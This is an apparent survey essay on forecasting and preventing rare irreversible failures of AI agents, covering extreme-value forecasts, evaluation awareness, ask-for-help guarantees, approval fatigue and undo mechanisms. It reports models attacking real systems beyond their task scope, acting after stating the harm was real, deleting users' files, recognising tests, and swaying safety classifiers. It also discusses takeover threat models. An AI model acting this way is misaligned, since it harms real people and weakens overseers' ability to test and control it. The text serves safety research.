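A count of trials without failures doesn't show how close each one came to failing. A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model's output will show the unwanted behaviour for each test prompt, and use these estimates to predict failures at a larger scale than the test. They can estimate the probability by sampling many outputs or, for a specific output, compute it directly from the model.

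Most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, and Jones and colleagues found that these follow a regular pattern. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under their method, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then fail about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could test 1,000 prompts, see no failures, and still predict a serious problem at 100,000.

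The method fits a straight line to the ten highest values of −log(−log *p*), where *p* is a prompt's failure probability, plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a line like this under fairly general conditions. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, about half as often as with a simpler method.

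This improves on the rule of three, but the company's target is still hard to reach. If a forecast may be off by a factor of ten, testers can't use it to distinguish a 1% chance of a permanent error from a 10% chance. The method assumes that test prompts and live prompts come from the same distribution, and the fit depends on only ten prompts. Jones and colleagues also worked mainly with single answers to single prompts, which can be resampled without resetting the environment. To estimate how close the operations agent came to deleting a record on step 40, testers would have to restore the sandbox to that step hundreds of times.

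### Tests that reach the real world

Testers who run repeated trials also assume that a failed trial does no lasting harm, because they can discard the sandbox. This assumption was false in several tests in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. In one incident, the model deleted records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its test runs after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had reached an outside company's infrastructure.

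The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a similar incident in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access, which was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. AISI paused its riskiest security tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

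The two cases had very different failure rates. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's figure is about 1 in 5. The models, tasks and access differed, and a failure rate always depends on both the policy and the set of starting states, so neither figure describes a model alone.

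Anthropic had no warning of behaviour this serious from its pre-release tests. It had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Repeating the existing tests would have tightened the bound for the situations they covered but provided no information about this one.

Large test campaigns also give containment more chances to fail. If a sandbox leaks in one run in 10 million, the system could escape in about 30 of 300 million trials. Most of those leaks may be harmless, but a company testing for rare and permanent errors has to count any such errors its tests might cause.

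### Rewinding a test on purpose

Some tests rewind to a chosen point instead of restarting, so testers can investigate why a model did something and what else it might have done.

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for failures by using an AI auditor that plays the user, invents the results of the tested model's tool calls, and can roll the conversation back to try a different message from the same point. Anthropic first tried it on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Some models tried to report an organisation for wrongdoing even when the scenario made its conduct plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Rolling back until something goes wrong shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in use. If the auditor finds a failure on the thirtieth branch, the 29 branches without one also count as evidence.

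Researchers can also resample a model's reasoning from a chosen sentence onward. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues did this in *Thought Branches* (2025), using scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail anyone, although a reader of one transcript could easily have taken them for the motive.

Anthropic used the same approach on its incidents. Its researchers cut a transcript at a chosen action, sometimes edited what came before, and let the model continue while another model simulated the results of its tool calls. In one incident, an internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. When the researchers resampled from nearby points, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its decision to stop may have been luck rather than good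 judgement. The original transcript alone could not have shown this.

Other reruns showed how much a small change in the starting state can matter. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when its context ended with a reminder to stay within the scope of its task. It stopped in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and never stopped without one. A test that always puts the safety instruction last would therefore make the model look much more compliant than a test that lets it work for a while after the instruction.

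*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) applies a similar method to AISI's incident. A long-running agent periodically replaces the older part of its context with a summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 shortly before a harmful action, edited this summary to add evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation. They also questioned it directly, and after about four edits it said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. It nevertheless continued in every sample, even with 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

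Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often took an action after saying, when asked, that it would do real harm. So a model's acceptable answers about an action are weak evidence of what it will do, even when the answers and the action come from the same saved context.

These experiments rewind the model exactly, but they have to replace the real systems with a simulator. Each replay also includes whatever the model had done before the point where it restarts. Anthropic warns that some misbehaviour in its reruns may continue what the model was already doing, and that repeated samples from the same action are highly correlated, so extra samples add little precision. Even a thousand continuations of one transcript, though good evidence about that transcript, are weak evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

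### Models that notice the test

Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their rewinding experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A model's next action depends partly on its context. If the context contains signs of a test, the trial doesn't start from a state that the model will meet in use, which breaks the assumption about starting states.

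Models now commonly recognize tests. Apollo Research (2026) lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated in their reasoning about being in a test environment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

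A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and even if it does, it may not behave differently. But suppose, as a bad case, that a model recognises 96% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only 4% of the trials then provide evidence about live behaviour, so the bound rises from 3/*N* to 75/*N*, and the company needs 7.5 billion clean trials instead of 300 million. Even this assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of live use. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough.

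A better correction would require knowing how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and reported that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether these choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is sound, because testers need both the direction and the size of the change to adjust a failure rate.

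Suspecting a test doesn't affect models' behaviour in a consistent direction. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models partly because it suspected a test of its alignment, and models with that suspicion generally don't attack. In the 2026 incidents, however, models attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a true simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even though the situation was simulated. That seems right, since Mythos 5 wrongly said the same about real people.

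Results are harder to interpret when a test finds no misbehavior. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But it tried only a limited number of scenarios, and it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they detected that they were being tested.

Testers can make their environments more convincing, but the most convincing ones contain real accounts and connections, so a mistake there affects real people. Christiano's random review of live decisions avoids this trade-off because the model has no test to recognise, but reviewers find a permanent error only after it has done damage.

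### The first critical try

These difficulties are central to an argument about advanced AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, put forward in *AGI Ruin* (2022). People must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because failure at that point would end the chance to try again. The argument has four premises:

1. At some point, AI systems will be able to cause a failure from which humanity can't recover, such as a permanent loss of control over its own future.
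2. If that failure happens, nobody gets a second attempt.
3. Any trial before that point must be safe, which means that the systems in it either can't cause the failure or can't do so outside a sandbox.
4. Success in safe trials doesn't fully establish success in the critical case, because the systems may be more capable by then, or may behave differently when they have a real opportunity.

People will therefore have to rely on a method that they have never tested under the conditions where it matters most. The method may still work, and earlier trials may still be useful.

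The second premise is true by definition, and the third nearly so. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith mainly examines the first in *On "First Critical Tries" in AI Alignment* (2024). He ties the critical try to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems could take over from humanity if they tried. One system might be able to do this alone, or several might, either by coordinating or by happening to seek power over the same period, whether short or long. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent any single system from gaining this ability, and should try to. Cases involving many systems would be harder to avoid if people still used very capable agents throughout the economy. The critical try therefore results partly from how people choose to deploy AI, much as a company chooses whether a single call can erase both its database and the backups.

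The problem lasts longer than the word "first" suggests. If systems remain able to cause an unrecoverable failure, every later occasion is critical too. If each occasion has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of getting through 100 of them is about 37%, which is the all-tries measure with no retries.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try but rejects the claim that people can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures before it. How much they can learn depends on what they are testing. A company that wants to erase an old database can rehearse on a copy, and the rehearsal is excellent evidence because the database software will respond the same way to the same command. A rehearsal of the agent's own choices is weaker evidence if the agent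 can tell a copy from the original.

Near misses are the best support for Christiano's reply. The 2026 incidents happened on the real internet, so they were not artefacts of an unrealistic test, and the failures were recoverable enough to study. Anthropic traced them to two habits, recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. It had already seen milder forms of both and has since added tests for them. If dangerous failures generally appear in mild forms first, developers will get many chances to correct them.

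That is plausible for recklessness, which shows up whenever a task is hard enough. It is much less plausible for a system that behaves well because it expects a takeover attempt to fail, since it would have no reason to make a small attempt first. Nothing in the 2026 incidents points to such a system. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight. But the absence of near misses would be poor evidence that no such system exists.

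Near misses also help only if someone notices them. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026 and was discovered in August, after the first search had missed it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Gradual deployment is meant to produce near misses while keeping any harm manageable. The operations agent might begin by archiving records, then delete them with a 48-hour grace period, and only later delete them permanently. Each stage provides live evidence in conditions close to those of the next, which is better than moving straight from a sandbox to full permissions. The last stage still differs in kind from the one before, because the agent's whole record before that stage comes from a period when somebody could have restored what it deleted.

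## Asking for help when an error would be permanent

Once the operations agent can delete records permanently, it can't safely learn by trial which deletions do harm, but it can ask its supervisor. In Heaven or Hell, one of two untried actions leads to permanent loss, and the agent can avoid that loss by asking one question to a mentor who knows which action is which.

An agent that asked at every step would be as safe as its mentor, but the mentor would have to choose every action. The agent should therefore do nearly as well as the mentor over the whole run, while the share of steps at which it asks falls towards zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve both in an environment with traps and infinitely many states, without resets or any initial knowledge of the environment.

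### When to ask

Their agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes a reward. It starts with a set of candidate policies, one of which is the mentor's, and it can measure the distance between two states. At each step it does the following:

1. A default policy, which is a weighted vote of the candidates, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states in which it has asked before, keeps those where the mentor took the proposed action, and finds the one nearest to the current state.
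3. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor would do, and stores the state with the answer.
5. At a fixed share of steps, chosen at random, the agent also asks in order to improve the default policy. It reduces the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently from the mentor.

Under the second rule, the agent may ask for help no matter how many similar states it has seen. For example, it will ask if the default policy proposes deleting a record and the supervisor has always archived records like it.

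Borrowing an answer from a nearby state is safe only if similar states call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. Let μ(*s*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning an irreparable error, when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Let *m*(*s*) be the mentor's action in *s*. Then for some constant *L* and any two states *s* and *s′*,

|μ(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *m*(*s′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance from *s* to *s′*)

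The left side is the change in risk from reusing the mentor's answer for *s′* in state *s*. If *L* is 1, reusing an answer from a state 0.01 away adds at most one percentage point of risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer if they are otherwise alike.

The assumption can fail if the distance leaves out something that matters, just as matching rollouts only by the page they reach can hide whether a record has a backup. If the distance ignores backups, it can be zero for two states that call for opposite actions, and then no value of *L* satisfies the formula. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the states would put them far apart. The agent only needs to know how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about, not the description or the value of *L*. But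 it still needs a source for this distance, and the distance has to reflect the danger.

### Why the total risk has to shrink

An ordinary no-regret guarantee only ensures that the average loss per step goes to zero, which is too weak when one error can end the run. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe at each step is 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of steps. For a million steps that is 1 in 1,000, and it goes to zero as runs get longer. But the chance of getting through all million steps is 0.999^1,000,000, which is practically zero. For the total chance of catastrophe to go to zero as runs get longer, the risk per step has to fall faster than 1/*T*.

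This is possible, even though risk can only accumulate during a run, because ε is chosen to suit the run's length. An agent that will run for longer uses a stricter standard of familiarity from the first step.

If *n* numbers describe a state, and we ignore constants and logarithms, Plaut and colleagues' bounds are:

- added chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor: *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2))
- number of questions: *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

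With two dimensions and a million steps, the agent sets ε to 0.01 and asks at random on about 100,000 steps. This trains the default policy well enough that it disagrees with the mentor only about ten times. If the agent acts on one of these mistaken proposals without asking, the mentor must have taken the same action in a state at most 0.01 away, so each mistake adds at most 0.01 to the risk (taking *L* as 1), and ten add at most 0.1. The agent asks only about 10,000 more questions because of unfamiliar states, roughly the number of 0.01-by-0.01 squares that fit into a unit square.

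A catastrophe can reduce total reward by at most about *T* units. If *T* is 1,000,000 and the added probability of catastrophe is 0.1, the regret is at most about 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 100,000 units. This reasoning leads to the main theorem, stated here informally: under standard assumptions of learning theory, there is an algorithm whose regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than *T*, even in infinite environments with traps. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind.

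### The cost of a rich environment

The bounds get much worse as the number of dimensions grows. The table applies them to a run of a million steps.

| Dimensions | Distance that counts as familiar | Added chance of catastrophe | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 320,000 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 530,000 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 930,000 |

If the operations agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, it would ask about 100 questions in the first row's case. At two minutes each, answering them would take the supervisor more than three hours. In the third row's case, it would ask 530 questions a day, which would take nearly 18 hours to answer, and the added risk could still be 53%. Lowering that risk to 10% in ten dimensions would take a run of 10²² steps.

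Describing a company's records, drafts and customers takes far more than ten numbers. Taken literally, the theorem therefore allows the operations agent to ask about nearly everything and still gives almost no assurance. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are only barely sublinear when *n* is large, and suggest starting with a set of recorded examples so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every region of the state space. A language model already has something like this, since its training text describes what a deletion command does. The states it encounters may also differ in fewer important ways than their full description suggests. A real agent could therefore probably ask much less often than the table implies, but the theorem doesn't show that this would be safe.

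Safely limiting how often an agent asks for help still requires some assumption about the mentor's policy. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an agent either keeps asking all the time or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The positive result relies on the mentor's policy belonging to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods when mistakes are recoverable.

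### What other guarantees ask of the mentor

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent can delegate a step to an advisor, who acts in its place. The advisor must never enter a trap, but needs only a small chance of taking the best long-term action in every state. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates.

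Kosoy's agent can end up much better than its advisor, because it approaches the best possible policy even if the advisor rarely chooses well. Plaut and colleagues' agent is only guaranteed to come close to its mentor. If we count only how Kosoy's bounds scale with the planning horizon, a horizon of about a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000 and only about 32 delegations. But the worst-case regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. With ten hypotheses, this multiplies the bound by about 32, to about a million, which is the most the agent could lose anyway. The proof also requires a finite number of states, while a company's records and mailboxes are practically never in the same state twice.

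Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, assume a different kind of help. The learner specifies a policy and requests a rollout of it, so the helper needs no judgement. In a large class of environments with traps, regret grows as √*T* and the number of requested transitions as log *T*. For a million steps, that is about 1,000 and 14, ignoring constants. However, a helper who runs the policy on the live system may fall into the trap, so the method needs a copy of the environment or an accurate simulator. This brings back the reset assumption, except that someone else provides the reset. Plaut, Zhu and Russell add that the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to *T*.

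In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) assume almost nothing about the mentor's skill or the environment. Their agent considers a very large set of world models and updates the probability of each as it observes more. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of the total probability, say 95%, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case among them. It hands control to the mentor when the mentor might do much better than this worst case, or when every option has a worst case of zero.

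The agent avoids unprecedented events even if nobody has described them to it. Suppose nobody has ever deleted a last copy. One model in the agent's set matches the true model on everything so far, but predicts that all rewards will be zero forever after the first such deletion. The agent's observations can't count against this prediction, because no such deletion has happened. As long as this model is among those the agent considers, deleting a last copy has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or hands over. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the model's initial probability. If *w* is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to bring this bound down to 1%.

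This degree of pessimism also discourages harmless novelty, such as the first email in Portuguese. Once the mentor has deleted a last copy, the guarantee no longer covers that event, although it may still cover narrower ones, such as deleting a last copy of a contract. Cohen and Hutter also show that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but they measure this from whatever situation the agent has reached. The guarantees that count an agent in Hell as a success measure performance the same way. No computer could run the full version of the agent, which they present as an ideal to approximate.

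### Demonstrations and permissions

All these guarantees except Maillard and colleagues' rely on a mentor who acts safely, but such a mentor may not be good at spotting danger in someone else's plan. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor monitoring an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions, simply because the sequence is too complicated to stumble into.

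Deployed agents mostly ask for permission rather than a demonstration. The operations agent writes a command, and its supervisor clicks "approve" or "deny". A supervisor who would never write a command that erases every backup may still approve one if it is the ninth line of a script. None of the theorems covers this arrangement. The agent could get closer to the setting they assume by describing the situation and letting the supervisor choose the action, but this takes more of the supervisor's time.

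The proofs also assume that the answer arrives before anything changes. A supervisor might approve deleting a record because it has a backup, but if the backup expires before the deletion, the approval is no longer valid. Waiting can also do harm, for instance when a suspicious payment is about to go through. OpenAI describes a compromise in GPT-6 Astra, which can ask a question and meanwhile continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits on consequential decisions. This saves time but relies on the model to recognise which decisions are consequential.

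Manipulation is not a concern in Plaut and colleagues' model, because the mentor's answer depends only on the state and the agent gains no reward by influencing it. But a language-model agent writes the message that its supervisor reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the programming agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because these could persuade it to make a bad decision. In tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic thinks this is partly because the agent's framing influences the decision. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive, and a human supervisor who reads the same explanations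 could be influenced in the same way.

### Knowing when to ask

The theorem also assumes that the agent can tell when a state is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector for inputs unlike any seen before, and building one remains a major open problem. With two dimensions and a million steps, as above, their bounds give about 10,000 questions from unfamiliar states. If the detector missed 1% of those states, the agent would act without help in about 100 of them, and the bound on added risk would no longer apply.

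A poor measure of similarity can mislead an agent. In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. In effect, the agent compared spelling when it should have checked ownership. Other agents mistook a shared resource for a test resource. An agent that makes such a mistake has no reason to ask for help, because the situation looks familiar.

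The same thing seems to have happened when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in a handful of cases the model, running with full access and no sandbox, tried to redirect a variable to a temporary directory and accidentally erased the user's home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. It had already noted in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks, that the model might take destructive actions instead of asking.

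Noticing the danger isn't always enough. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. A better detector of unfamiliar states wouldn't help in such cases, because the agent also has to stop when it detects one.

Developers publish more about whether agents avoid destructive actions than about whether they ask first. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards for its web-browsing agent. OwnYourAI, a secondary source, reports scores for avoiding destructive actions rising from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, both OpenAI programming models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially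 destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

This is real progress, but it doesn't measure help-seeking. An agent can score well on avoidance by asking a mentor for help, but also by refusing or finding a safer method. To learn whether an agent asks at the right times, testers would need to measure the share of dangerous actions it asks about first and the share of harmless actions it asks about needlessly.

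### How often people approve without checking

Even a perfectly timed question helps only if the person answering it pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured.

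They stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even at the two-dimensional rate of 100 questions a day, the operations agent's supervisor would reach 50 prompts within half a day.

The chance that a supervisor stops a dangerous action is roughly the chance that the agent asks first multiplied by the chance that the supervisor notices the danger. If an agent asked before 90% of its dangerous actions and the supervisor were as attentive as these testers, the supervisor would stop only about 12% of those actions.

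The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, so people guarding a live database probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making automatic review the default. But the decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the testers had equally little at stake at the beginning. Users' own settings suggest the same fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

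People add little as a second check if they approve nearly everything. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

The classifier does less well on agents' real mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave it 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite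 the project's history. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

Anthropic looked at sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did.

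After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops. Stopping is usually a good default for a programming agent, but it could leave the operations agent halfway through moving records from one database to another.

Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. In its data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect changed preferences, not safety concerns, but they show that people do read plans. Review might therefore be more useful if a supervisor read one plan for the whole deletion job, including how the agent will check for backups, instead of approving 500 commands. The supervisor would then have to trust the agent to follow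 the plan and to ask again if it finds a record the plan doesn't cover.

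## Undoing, avoiding and simulating irreversible actions

If a supervisor approves a bad deletion without reading it, the record is lost unless another safeguard protects it. The company can make deletions reversible, keep the agent from making them, or have the agent try them in a simulation first. All three can work when nobody is watching, but none protects against every kind of harm.

### Snapshots and delayed commitment

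The simplest way to undo something is to load a snapshot, but on a shared system this also undoes everyone else's work since the snapshot. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong record at 10:30, and the company restores its 9:00 snapshot at 11:00. If 40 colleagues each make ten changes an hour, the company loses about 800 of their changes. It is usually better to save the old version of each object just before the agent changes it, so that engineers can restore only that object.

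The company can also hold a change back until it is sure. In Metere's scheme, a buffer makes file writes reversible by keeping them in memory and committing them only after the operation has succeeded and a log has recorded it. The buffer doesn't cover sent emails, but Metere counts a message as reversible while it is in a queue the operator controls. By that standard, an outbox that holds every email for ten minutes makes each one reversible during that time.

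Delaying an outgoing email helps only if a person or a program notices the error before the email is sent. A longer delay leaves more time to catch errors, but a password reset email that arrives a day late is useless. The delay also holds up any work that depends on the customer's reply.

### Compensating in reverse order

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, two database researchers, proposed the *saga* pattern in 1987 for long jobs whose steps take effect one at a time. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt it to language-model agents. A saga pairs each step *T_i* with a compensating action *C_i*. If step *j* fails, the software runs *C_{j−1}*, then *C_{j−2}*, and so on back to *C_1*. The operations agent might move a customer to a new contract like this:

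| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a new account number | Release the number |
| 2 | Charge a setup fee to that account | Refund the fee |
| 3 | Email a confirmation | Email a correction |
| 4 | Close the old account | None needed if this step fails |

If step 4 fails, the agent sends the correction, refunds the fee and releases the number, in that order, because the refund needs an account to go to. A step that has no compensation, such as deleting the old contract, should come last, so that no later step can fail and leave the company wanting the contract back.

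Compensation can leave lasting effects, so Chang and Geng overstate its result when they describe it as a return to the original state. In their own example of booking a trip, cancelling a flight costs a fee. In the contract example, the customer ends up with two confusing emails, plus a charge and a refund on their statement.

Compensation also requires an accurate record of what has happened, which language models do not always keep reliably. Chang and Geng tested several models on four scheduling puzzles in March 2025. In one, friends were driving to a wedding when, at 1:00, news arrived of a traffic jam near the airport. DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which a driver set out for the airport just after 1:00, although the original schedule already had that driver there at 12:40. SagaLLM avoids such mistakes by keeping a log of completed actions outside the model's context, along with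 a graph of the dependencies between steps.

The puzzles are weak evidence about compensation itself. Chang and Geng give no success rates, and their system never had to cancel a real booking. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but OpenAI's o1 also produced a schedule that got everyone to the photographs on time.

Sagas are harder to run when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with other agents whose actions came in between. For example, if a second agent has already spent the customer's setup fee on a licence, refunding the fee leaves the company paying for the licence.

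### Undo and retry

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, give the clearest measurement of what undoing is worth to a working agent. STRATUS is a group of language-model agents that repair failing cloud services. It works in small batches of commands, as follows:

1. The system records the current state and its severity, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines.
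2. An agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity between batches never exceeds its starting value. In one of their illustrations, a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. To meet the second condition, STRATUS rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

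They tested three versions, all based on GPT-4o, on 13 repair problems in an emulated cloud:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undoing | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts, undoing each failure | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying alone hardly helped, because each attempt had to start with whatever damage the previous one had left. Although there were only thirteen problems, the difference is large.

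The guarantee doesn't prevent harm during a failed attempt, when severity can rise to 30. The intermediate states that Chen and colleagues call hidden are hidden only from the other agents. Anyone using the service at the time would notice the outage, and undoing the commands wouldn't restore the time they lost. The severity measure also doesn't account for disclosure, so a repair that published private logs would count as a success if it cleared the alerts.

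### When the confirmation gets lost

An agent can't undo an action correctly if it doesn't know whether the action took effect. Suppose the operations agent charges a customer $1,200 and the payment service completes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent may charge the customer twice if it tries again, or leave a charge that nobody has recorded if it gives up.

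*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 12 office workflows, running each trial once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Two small open models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they could complete a task normally, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried duplicated a real effect in 53.3% of trials. Commercial models, tested in extensions of the benchmark, showed the same gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

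The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label attached to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. Only three of the 12 services supported such keys. On those three, recovery was perfect with no duplicates, but the duplicate rate across all 12 fell only to 45.4%. With a local journal of the agent's actions, the rate was 51.7%, little better than with blind retrying, because the journal recorded what the agent had sent but not whether the server had acted on it.

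So whether the agent can recover depends largely on other organisations' software. Even where a server supports keys, the agent has to send the same key when it repeats a request. Sah and colleagues derive the key from the task and the details of the request. A restored agent that words its request differently, as agents did in the *ACRFence* experiments, could therefore produce a new key and a second charge.

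### Changing the instructions halfway

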